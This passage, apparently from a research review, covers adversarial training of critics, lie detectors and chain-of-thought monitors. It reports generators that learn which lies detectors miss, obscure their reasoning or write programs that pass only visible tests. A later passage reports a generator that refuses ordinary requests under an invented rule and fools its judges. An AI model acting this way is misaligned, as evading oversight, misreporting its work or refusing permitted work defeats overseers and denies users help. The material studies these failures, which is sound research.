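The critique model's average accuracy on ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions with labelled errors, rose from 70.8% before the game to 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two. On two other collections, Chen and colleagues reported separate results for correct and incorrect steps:

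| Critique model | PRM800K: correct steps accepted | PRM800K: errors caught | DeltaBench: correct steps accepted | DeltaBench: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted only | 24.1% | 81.6% | 21.8% | 74.7% |
| Self-Play Critic before the game | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| After one round | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| After two rounds | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

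The prompted model objected to about three-quarters of the correct steps, so a critique model can invent faults before any reward encourages it to. On PRM800K, the first round of the game made the Self-Play Critic object to more correct steps, even though its training included such steps, but the second round reversed this. On DeltaBench, which contains longer reasoning, the first round made it object to fewer correct steps, so the game did not consistently increase false objections.

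The second round improved accuracy only after Chen and colleagues changed the sneaky generator's opponent. The generator first played the latest critique model, which it fooled just 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered ProcessBench accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. It then played the earlier critique model, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Retraining that earlier model on games from both rounds produced the 77.7% result.

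The study then used the finished critique model to reject bad steps while other models solved problems. With majority voting over five attempts, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct improved from 82.0% to 85.2% on MATH500 and from 16.7% to 23.3% on the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems, so the second gain is two more problems solved. The study did not train a solver on the critique model's verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the model would still judge steps accurately if a generator were learning to satisfy it.

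### Checking the likeliest fault

*RLAC* (2025) describes a game that trains the generator. For each output, the critique model names one fault that it considers likely, and an external validator checks whether the fault is real. If it is, the critique model earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed, so an invented fault earns the critique model nothing and doesn't penalise the generator.

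The method is based on the idea that an output is completely correct only if it passes the hardest check anyone could apply to it. Let $R(s,a,c)$ be 1 if output $a$ for task $s$ passes check $c$, and 0 otherwise. The game is then

$$\max_{\text{generator}}\;\min_{\text{critique model}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,c)\big].$$

A single check would be as good as checking everything if the critique model found a fault whenever there was one. But real critique models can miss faults, and the generator then earns full reward for a flawed output.

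The researchers tested the method on short biographies, with a validator that compared claims with Wikipedia. In eight-sentence biographies, the share of facts that an 8-billion-parameter generator got right rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and used 5.7 times as many validator calls. Training on a fixed reward model reached 72.3%.

At first, the share of correct facts fell from 65.3% to 64.1%. The critique model had not yet learned to find obvious errors and often named trivial or nonexistent ones, so it gave the generator little useful guidance. Outside checks remove the reward for inventing errors, but a new critique model still has to learn to find real ones.

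With a 4-billion-parameter generator, the researchers compared the full method with two altered versions:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Fixed critique model | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Co-trained critique model | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

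The fixed critique model produced a slightly higher share of correct facts, but only because the generator stated fewer facts. Co-training produced almost the same share and increased the number of correct facts. The validator soon rejected about 81% of the fixed model's objections, compared with about 60% of the co-trained model's by round 16. The generator had learned to avoid the faults that the fixed model usually flagged.

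The same happened with computer code, where the critique model proposed test cases. Over three rounds, the share of the fixed model's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the co-trained model's share stayed above 39%. On HumanEval, a standard test of 164 coding problems, the generator passed 93.3% after co-training and 92.1% with the fixed model, a difference of two problems. The evidence that fixed critique models become less useful is therefore stronger than the evidence that co-training produces much better code.

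Training with the random verdicts left the generator slightly worse than not training it, so the method depends on the validator as well as the critique model. The method also covers only faults that the validator can check. A biography that leaves out a criminal conviction could mislead readers even if everything it states is true, and a validator that checks only the stated facts would not penalise it.

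## What happens when a monitor's verdict becomes a reward?

A monitor checks for misbehaviour, such as a false report or a program that only appears to work. Developers can use its verdicts just for oversight, where a flag alerts a person, blocks an action or pauses the run, but the generator isn't trained on it. They can also train the generator on the verdicts by lowering the reward for every flagged output, which makes the monitor a critic like any other.

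A generator can avoid flags by behaving well or by only appearing to, and both earn the same reward. Researchers have observed the second outcome in several experiments. It is a form of over-optimisation in which developers also can no longer rely on the monitor to reveal the problem.

Monitoring a generator without training on the verdict also puts some pressure on it, but much less than a reward does. Suppose 30% of training runs produce a misbehaving model, and the monitor catches 90% of those models and never flags a good one. If developers discard every flagged run, about 4% of the models they keep will misbehave. That selection happens once per run, while a reward acts on every output for thousands of steps.

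### When does an undetected lie pay?

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) assign a reward of 1 to a truthful answer, −1 to a lie that the detector catches, and 2 to a lie that it misses. The missed lie earns the most because they assume that people prefer a lie to the truth when they don't notice it.

Let $m$ be the miss rate, the share of lies that the detector fails to catch. If it misses lies at random, a lie earns on average

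$$2m-(1-m)=3m-1,$$

which is more than the truth earns only if $m$ is above two-thirds. With a miss rate of 20%, a lie earns −0.4 on average, and honesty wins easily.

But suppose the detector always misses one kind of lie, so that lies of that kind always receive a reward of 2. The miss rate then reflects how common such lies were before training, not the reward they receive. The KL penalty determines how far the generator can move towards them. The table shows where training would end for a generator that starts truthful 90% of the time.

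| KL coefficient | Undetected lies, 20% miss rate | Undetected lies, 5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 6% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 99.2% |

With a strong penalty, the better detector keeps lies rare. With a weak one, it makes almost no difference to the end point.

The miss rate can still affect whether training reaches that outcome, because the generator has to produce an undetected lie before it can learn from one. About 15% of groups of eight answers contain such a lie at the higher miss rate, and 4% do at the lower one. A short run could also give a false impression of success. In the simple model that Shang and colleagues analysed, with a 20% miss rate, the initial push towards the truth is over five times as large as the push towards undetected lies, because the caught lies lower the average reward. Once the caught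 lies are gone, the truth earns slightly less than average, and only the undetected lies gain.

This generator can easily tell the truth. On a hard programming problem, honest success is rare, so there may be little good behaviour to reinforce, and the generator may find a way to look good to the monitor before it finds an honest solution.

### Lie detectors in preference learning

Cundy and Gleave tested these conditions with about 65,000 artificial conversations. In one, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. The assistant's instructions include a log of a serious fault, and the assistant can either report the fault or deny it.

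The detector was a simple classifier that read the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the conversations, using their true labels, then used it to help simulated labellers choose between the honest and deceptive answers in the rest. By their formula, the labellers chose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time (the paper gives 5% for the second figure, which doesn't follow from its rewards). Cundy and Gleave then trained a generator on those choices, using either GRPO with a reward model or DPO without one.

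With GRPO, the rate of lying rose abruptly once the detector's miss rate reached roughly 25% to 30%. A generator trained with a detector that missed 5% of lies lied in 8% of its answers, while one trained with a detector that missed 43% lied in 93%. Lying at random would increase the reward only at miss rates above two-thirds. The rise came far below that, which suggests that the generators had learned which lies the detector missed.

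The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was poor. At a miss rate of about 32%, a strong penalty pushed the share of lies towards zero, but with a penalty coefficient below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a miss rate of about 9%, the penalty had much less effect. Cundy and Gleave think the reward model had seen too few undetected lies to learn that the labellers preferred them. When they trained the reward model on the exact rewards, the generators usually lied more at the same miss rate. Some of the honesty therefore came from a weakness in the reward model, and a better reward model might remove that honesty.

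DPO doesn't sample from the generator during training, so the generator has little chance to learn what escapes the detector. With DPO, the share of lies rose gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic miss rates.

Cundy and Gleave conclude that this kind of training is safest when four conditions hold:

- The detector catches more than 90% of lies on relevant data.
- The training algorithm learns from existing answers and does not explore.
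- A strong penalty holds the generator close to a trusted, honest model.
- A separate monitor, which plays no part in the labelling, checks for adaptation.

Developers may find these conditions hard to meet. Cundy and Gleave note that training for reasoning models now uses ever weaker KL penalties, and that algorithms that explore usually produce better models. Their dataset has no measure of how good an honest answer is, so the experiment couldn't show how much avoiding exploration would reduce answer quality. It also used only one dataset, whose test conversations closely resembled the training ones, and models of at most 8 billion parameters. The detector always read the activations of the original model, which training left unchanged. A detector that read the generator's activations would face a further risk, because training could change them.

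*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* considers a different kind of condition, which is how a reward on a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) relates to the reward on its output. If reasoning that scores well also helps the model reach a correct output, training should reinforce useful, transparent reasoning. The paper's framework predicted when monitoring would become less effective in two small tasks, one involving hidden flaws in code and the other tracking a series of coin flips. Real training combines many rewards, which may be much harder to classify in advance.

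### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI proposed keeping the chain of thought out of the reward by hiding it from automated graders during reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI also recommended a live monitor that can alert a person on call and pause the training run.

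OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives two reasons to expect a model's chain of thought to stay informative when training never penalises what it contains. First, the model has no incentive to hide anything in it. Second, training favours reasoning that helps the model reach a high-scoring answer, so the chain of thought should contain some of the steps that led to that answer.

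This policy still allows a monitor's verdict on the model's actions to become a reward, and OpenAI suggests penalising models that exploit their test environments. Keeping graders away from the reasoning removes the most direct pressure on it, but *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that graders that see only outputs can still make the reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Reasoning also influences the output that follows it, so when safe-looking reasoning makes a high-scoring output more likely, training reinforces both. The paper proposes two changes to training that improved the balance between monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training.

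The policy is also hard to carry out perfectly. OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally scored the reasoning during some of its recent models' training. It looked for damage to monitorability and found little reason for concern. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. A limited amount of grading may therefore do little harm, though these findings don't show how much would be safe.

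### Rewarding informative reasoning without a monitor

Developers could also reward a generator when the monitor judges it correctly, whether the verdict is good or bad. A generator that misbehaves openly would then get more reward than one that hides its misbehaviour. But Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that this requires true labels for each kind of misbehaviour, and that earlier attempts brought only limited and inconsistent gains.

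They propose a reward that needs neither labels nor a monitor. It measures the mutual information between reasoning and output, meaning how much the reasoning tells a reader about the output beyond what the problem already does. For one problem $x$, the generator $\pi$ writes $n$ pieces of reasoning $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each followed by an output $o_i$ of length $|o_i|$. The reward for each pair is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i|x,z_i)-\log\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i|x,z_k)\right].$$

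Suppose there are four pairs, and one output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning but 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so before the division by length the reward is $\log(0.9/0.3)$, or about 1.1. If the output has a probability of 0.3 after all four, the reasoning makes no difference and the reward is 0. So even a good explanation gets no reward if the generator would have written the same output anyway.

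A high reward doesn't guarantee that anyone else can understand the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues' earlier theoretical work, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, shows that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor may be unable to extract it. A generator could even earn the reward with a private code. To discourage this, they penalise the generator when a given piece of reasoning leads to different outputs than it did before training, as would happen if a phrase took on a new meaning. They also cap the rewards of the most informative quarter of the reasoning, so that training concentrates on the rest.

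Two of their experiments used generators that earlier training had made badly behaved and hard to monitor. One generator wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The other was a customer-support model that denied known product defects.

| | Programs: before | Programs: after | Support: before | Support: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that misbehave | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
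| Share of those that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Misbehaving outputs that it misses | 85% | 17% | 34% | 2% |

The last row is the first row multiplied by the share of misbehaviour that the monitor fails to catch. In both tests, the monitor caught more of the remaining misbehaviour, but much of the improvement came from the generators behaving better. For the programs, Anwar and colleagues traced the gain mainly to the generator returning to reasoning that already led to correct code. The method may therefore work best when the generator still has good behaviour to return to.

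Without the penalty on changed outputs, the monitor caught 54.5% of the misbehaviour but also flagged 20.1% of the other programs, compared with 3.9% with the penalty. Only 20.7% of the programs really worked without the penalty, compared with 48.6% with it.

A third test used GPT-OSS-120B after training that rewarded shorter reasoning. A judge model rated the reasoning for completeness and readability, and the combined score on a set of science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

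For a model that had not been deliberately made harder to monitor, the training improved predictions of unsafe answers on three safety benchmarks. On one of them, a small monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers) rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. There is weaker evidence that the reasoning came to matter more for the final answer. The share of reasoning texts with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose in every comparison, for example from 37.4% to 41.9%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap and the texts also became longer.

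Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they tested artificial cases and that failures in more capable models might respond differently. They also leave open whether the gains would persist through further training, especially training that rewards the generator for avoiding a monitor's flags.

### Monitorability changes for other reasons too

The shortened reasoning in that third test became less informative even though the reward did not involve a monitor. Other ordinary training choices can also make reasoning less informative, while some can make it more informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor even when that is not a goal of the training, though allowing longer reasoning during training may reduce the gain.

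OpenAI's findings changed considerably during 2026. In March, its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described tests of 13 models on instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The share of reasoning that complied, called controllability, ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. OpenAI considered this reassuring, since a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it either. Controllability was lower when models reasoned for longer, and it fell more than tenfold as one 7-billion-parameter model was trained on maths.

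This was out of date by September. *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, in the Financial Express, reports that GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. These figures are for reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, so they aren't directly comparable with the March range, but the rise across the three models is large. OpenAI's standard tests also found that Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

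In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined possible causes. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could solve more problems without written reasoning, as could models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. The March result for reinforcement learning was different, but it came from one small model and one subject, so the effect may depend on the model and the training data.

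OpenAI expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. It measures whether a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning and whether it can follow instructions about that reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, because a model may write out its reasoning even when it doesn't have to, and may never use its control over that reasoning to hide anything. In some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitors, Inc. Russia reports.

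If monitorability falls after training against a monitor, the monitor's verdict may not be the cause. The same run may have shortened the reasoning, added model-generated data or produced a more capable model. To separate these causes, researchers would need to repeat the run with the same starting model, data and number of steps, but without the monitor's verdict in the reward.

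## How can a failing run be recognised?

The two players' losses, which training computes anyway, don't reliably show whether a run is failing. In ordinary training, a falling loss means that a model is getting better at a fixed task, whereas in co-training each loss compares a model with an opponent that is also changing. If a critic catches 70% of a generator's outputs at step 100 and the same share at step 1,000, both models may have improved a lot, or neither may have improved at all.

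### Measuring against the best reply

Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, note that GANs are hard to train partly because their losses don't track progress. They study a replacement called the duality gap, which *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) had already tested. The gap is the total that the two players could gain if each gave its best reply while the other stood still:

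$$\mathrm{DG}(G,D)=\max_{D'}V(D',G)-\min_{G'}V(D,G').$$

The duality gap is never negative, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In the game $V=xy$, with $x$ and $y$ each limited to the range −1 to 1, the gap is $|x|+|y|$. Suppose the players circle the equilibrium at a distance of 0.5. The value of the game swings between −0.125 and 0.125 and passes through 0, its equilibrium value, four times per lap. The gap never falls below 0.5, so it shows that the players have not settled.

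In the 2018 paper's tests on clusters of points, the gap fell to zero in the runs that settled on the true distribution. It also revealed runs in which the generator kept moving between clusters. But estimating the gap requires further training to find the best replies, and poor replies make it look smaller than it is. Sidheekh and colleagues therefore propose a more reliable way to estimate it. A positive gap also doesn't prove that the outputs are bad. Farnia and Ozdaglar's GANs made good images even though their generators could still improve their objective against a frozen discriminator.

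### When the critic does no better than chance

If a critic sees equal numbers of human and generated outputs and classifies half of them correctly, the generator may have succeeded or the critic may have broken. A better critic might still tell the outputs apart, so 50% accuracy doesn't show that the two distributions match. High accuracy is easier to interpret because it puts a lower bound on how much they differ.

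A discriminator's chance accuracy depends on how many texts it chooses between, so it isn't always 50%. Zhang and colleagues trained a discriminator to pick the one real text out of four, and before training it was right 25% to 29% of the time.

Outputs saved from the start of the run can help distinguish a successful generator from a broken critic. If the critic could once recognise those outputs as generated and no longer can, it has broken or forgotten what it learned. If it still recognises them but not the new ones, the generator has changed in a way this critic can't detect. Training a fresh critic on the new outputs then shows whether they still differ from human ones. This test can be too strict, since Arjovsky and Bottou's fresh discriminators reached 100% accuracy even when the generated pictures were very good.

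### Combining the readings

No single reading identifies a failure, but combinations of readings can narrow the possibilities. The table shows the expected pattern for each failure.

| Critic's accuracy on new outputs | Reward | KL divergence | Variety of outputs | Independent quality measure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly towards chance | Rises, scores still spread out | Rises | Steady | Rises | Training is working |
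| Near 100% | Low, almost no spread | Flat | Steady | Flat | Critic too strong |
| Near chance, even on old outputs | No clear trend | Rises | Steady | Flat or falling | Critic broken |
| High until the generator copies one feature | Rises as that feature changes | Rises | Often falls | Flat | Critic bound to a shortcut |
| Often falls | Keeps rising | Rises | Often falls | Rises, then falls | Critic too weak |
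| Swings | Swings | Swings | The commonest kind keeps changing | Swings | Circling |
| Drops after each generator update, then recovers | High, little spread | Rises | Falls | Each output still looks good | Mode collapse |

A run can show more than one of these patterns at once. If every metric is flat, including the KL divergence, the generator may have barely trained, as in Guan and Hou's debate experiment.

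*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. These are falling entropy, a collapsing spread of rewards, and sudden jumps in the KL divergence or the size of the gradient. The guide recommends setting a limit for each of these measures before the run starts.

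The spread of rewards and the variety of outputs need separate measurements. In *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language models trained to act over many steps, reward variance had a correlation of only −0.14 with output entropy. The study also found that outputs could follow the required format while depending little on the problem they were meant to answer. Measuring variety can miss this failure, because irrelevant outputs can still differ from one another.

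A run with a weak critic may show none of these warning signs, because the reward continues to look normal. In the table, its row can differ from successful training only in the independent quality measure. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the same point about RLHF, and adds that developers often skip independent evaluation or leave it until the end.

### A run that peaked at step 20

*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues, 2026) reports all of these readings except variety through a complete rise and fall in the generator's performance. The generator is a stock market simulator, not a language model. It writes a stream of orders to buy and sell Google shares, which a program executes as an exchange would. A Wasserstein critic learns to tell generated 500-message streams from real ones.

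The critic's gradient can't pass through the exchange program to the generator, so at each step the researchers made 16 slightly altered copies of the generator, scored their streams with the critic and moved the generator towards the better copies. A KL penalty kept the generator close to the original model.

The independent measure compared simulated and real trading on 21 statistics, such as the time between messages. The researchers ran training three times, with different random seeds, for 50 steps each. In all three runs, the error fell until about steps 15 to 20, when it was 16.4% to 21.7% below the original model's, and then rose. By step 50, two runs were back at roughly the original error and the third was 25.4% above it.

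The critic's AUC is the chance that it scores a random real stream above a random generated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC started at 0.62, fell to 0.51 at steps 20 to 25 and then recovered to 0.64. Bismuth and colleagues attribute the fall to the generator closing the gap that the critic could measure. In their account, the generator then kept raising its reward by exploiting the critic, and the AUC recovered as the critic learned to recognise the resulting streams.

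If the researchers had used only the critic to choose a checkpoint, selecting for the highest reward would have favoured late checkpoints, after realism had declined. The AUC would have been a better guide because its lowest point came close to the best checkpoints, but this is clear only in hindsight. At step 20, an AUC of 0.51 could equally have meant that the critic had broken. The values of 0.62 and 0.64 are almost the same, although one came from the first step of adversarial training and the other from generators whose quality had already declined.

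The critic's cross-entropy would have been even more misleading, because it was worst when the generator was near its best. It peaked near 0.80, around the time the AUC reached its lowest point. A critic that gave every stream a probability of one half would have scored 0.69. A critic that was guessing would have to answer 72% or 28% at random to score 0.80, so this critic was confident as well as wrong.

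The KL divergence did not show the turn either. In ten later runs of 30 steps, it rose steadily from 0.0020 at step 10 to 0.0062 at step 30.

For those ten runs, the researchers scored every second checkpoint on the 21 statistics and chose the best without using the critic. The chosen checkpoints came from steps 10 to 20. The researchers tested each one once on data from 28 later trading days, and the error was on average 17.6% lower than the original model's. To check that this wasn't just lucky selection, they put randomly altered versions of the original model through the same selection and test. The selected versions had 5.3% more error than the original.

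Selecting checkpoints independently of the critic can help even when the critic is bad. When the researchers built a critic on the generator's own internal features, higher rewards went with less realistic trading. The checkpoints chosen using the 21 statistics still had 21.4% less error on average, with reductions ranging from 11.5% to 28.2% across the three runs.

These results come from one stock and a generator with only 78.5 million parameters. The average also hides that one of the 21 statistics, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, became 34% less realistic. The critic saw the messages but not the list of outstanding orders, which determines that gap. Language is harder to evaluate because an essay has no equivalent of the 21 statistics, so researchers often use another model as the independent measure.

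### Scores from different rounds

Co-training produces a series of critics whose scores don't share a scale. A reward model trained on preferences learns only the difference between two outputs' scores, so adding 3 to all its scores would leave its loss unchanged. An average reward of 4 from one round's critic may therefore be no better than an average of 1 from another's.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, partly solve this by scoring the original generator's outputs with each reward model, then using the mean and standard deviation of those scores to rescale that model's later rewards. This gives the reward models a common starting point, but they can still reward different things.

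Another way to recognise a failing run is to hold a tournament. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) pitted a GAN's generators and discriminators against past and future versions of each other and calculated win rates and chess-style skill ratings. Suppose each round's generator fools its own critic half the time. If the third critic catches 90% of the first generator's outputs, the critics have improved. If it catches only 20%, they have lost some of their earlier ability, and the generator and critic may be cycling through the same strategies. However, the tournament only measures how well the models compete with each other, so a generator that has found a trick for fooling the critics can also get a high rating.

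A fixed test allows critics from different rounds to be compared. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a judge that trains alongside a solver. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a fixed set of comparisons, rose from 92.61% to 93.95% over the rounds, so it had not lost its general ability. But the test doesn't measure how well the judge evaluates the newest solver's answers, and a reward model's accuracy poorly predicts how well it trains another model.

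### Opponents the critic has not met

Tamber and colleagues also tested whether training against one attack protects a reward model from other attacks. Most attacks edited a rejected answer until it scored above the preferred one. The edits were simple changes to letters and words, word swaps chosen using the reward model's gradients, or word swaps suggested by a language model. Another attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeded if the score rose. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

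| Reward model trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| A combination | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The combination included every attack in the table except the swaps suggested by a language model, which still succeeded 97% of the time. These swaps needed 83 edits on average, compared with 49 against the original reward model. In a model that ranks search results, training against inserted sentences cut their success from 21.1% to 0.2% but raised the success of gradient-guided swaps from 97.9% to 100%.

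These rates are high partly because the attacker could try 256 changes at each of up to 512 steps. Tamber and colleagues show that a smaller budget makes a model look more robust than it is, so a reported success rate is hard to interpret unless the attacker's budget is reported with it.

The combined training still helped when the reward model was used to train a generator. A judge model preferred that generator's answers in 46.3% of comparisons and the answers of a generator trained on the ordinary reward model in 42.6%, with the rest tied.

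### A frozen judge can also be fooled

A fixed judge gives comparable scores, but a generator may still learn to fool it without training on it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate its 0-to-9 scores, then trained generators on the smaller judges' scores.

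Most generators trained on smaller judges that scored answers without reasoning first eventually got the maximum score of 9 from those judges, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Increasing the judge's size delayed this, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, the generators' gold scores kept rising. A judge's agreement with the gold judge on existing answers did not predict whether gold scores would rise or fall. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning had an agreement of 87.8 out of 100, compared with 85.9 for a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning, but only the judge with reasoning led to high gold scores.

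However, when the researchers read the answers of one highly rated generator, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests, citing an invented rule against them and praising its own refusal. They changed the gold judge's instructions to catch this, but the judge still rated such answers highly. GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, did too. On that benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter generator beat the baseline in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

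Agreement between several judges is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. *EvoRS* (2026) used three outside judges who did not know which method had produced each answer or what reward it had earned. Their scores differed, but all three ranked the same method first. Hiding that information prevents favouritism, but it does not protect against a trick that works on all three judges. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a stronger grader only for evaluation, which also helps, but that grader is gpt-oss-120b, the model that Liu and colleagues' generator fooled. Bukharin and colleagues warn that a language model used to count successful attacks may miss many of them, because the attacks can fool that model too. At least some outputs need human judgements or other reliable labels.

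### Designing the evaluation

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score makes that score too optimistic. If 15 checkpoints are equally good and each test score has an independent random error of 1 percentage point, the highest score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. In Bismuth and colleagues' first three runs, the chosen checkpoints had 19.4% less error than the original model on the data used to choose them, but 17.5% less on new data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, extends the warning to any diagnostic that developers use to stop training or add to the loss, because that diagnostic then comes under optimisation pressure too.

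A sound evaluation of an adversarially trained critic, and of the generator trained on it, would have five parts:

1. A frozen judge that supplied none of the rewards scores every checkpoint, so that all the scores share a scale.
2. People or a reliable program label a random sample of outputs. With 400 labels, the estimated share of correct outputs is uncertain by at most about 5 percentage points. Reading the sample can also reveal tricks that the scores miss.
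3. New opponents attack the finished critic, using methods and starting models that were absent from its training. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers against their saved verifiers, though with the same kind of model.
4. Several runs with different seeds show how much the result depends on luck. Bismuth and colleagues' ten runs reduced the error by between 11.3% and 23.9%, so a single run could have made the method look twice as good as another.
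5. A final test set stays closed until the researchers have chosen the checkpoints and settings. If they change the method after seeing the result, they need a new set.

The market-simulation study did much of this. The researchers used fixed statistics based on real trading, trained with ten seeds and ran the final test once. But they used the same 21 statistics to choose checkpoints and to test them, and they did not train new opponents against the finished critic. They suggest that such a critic could also be used alone to rank market simulators or flag unusual trading. That would need a separate test, because their critic could barely tell its own generator's best output from real trading.
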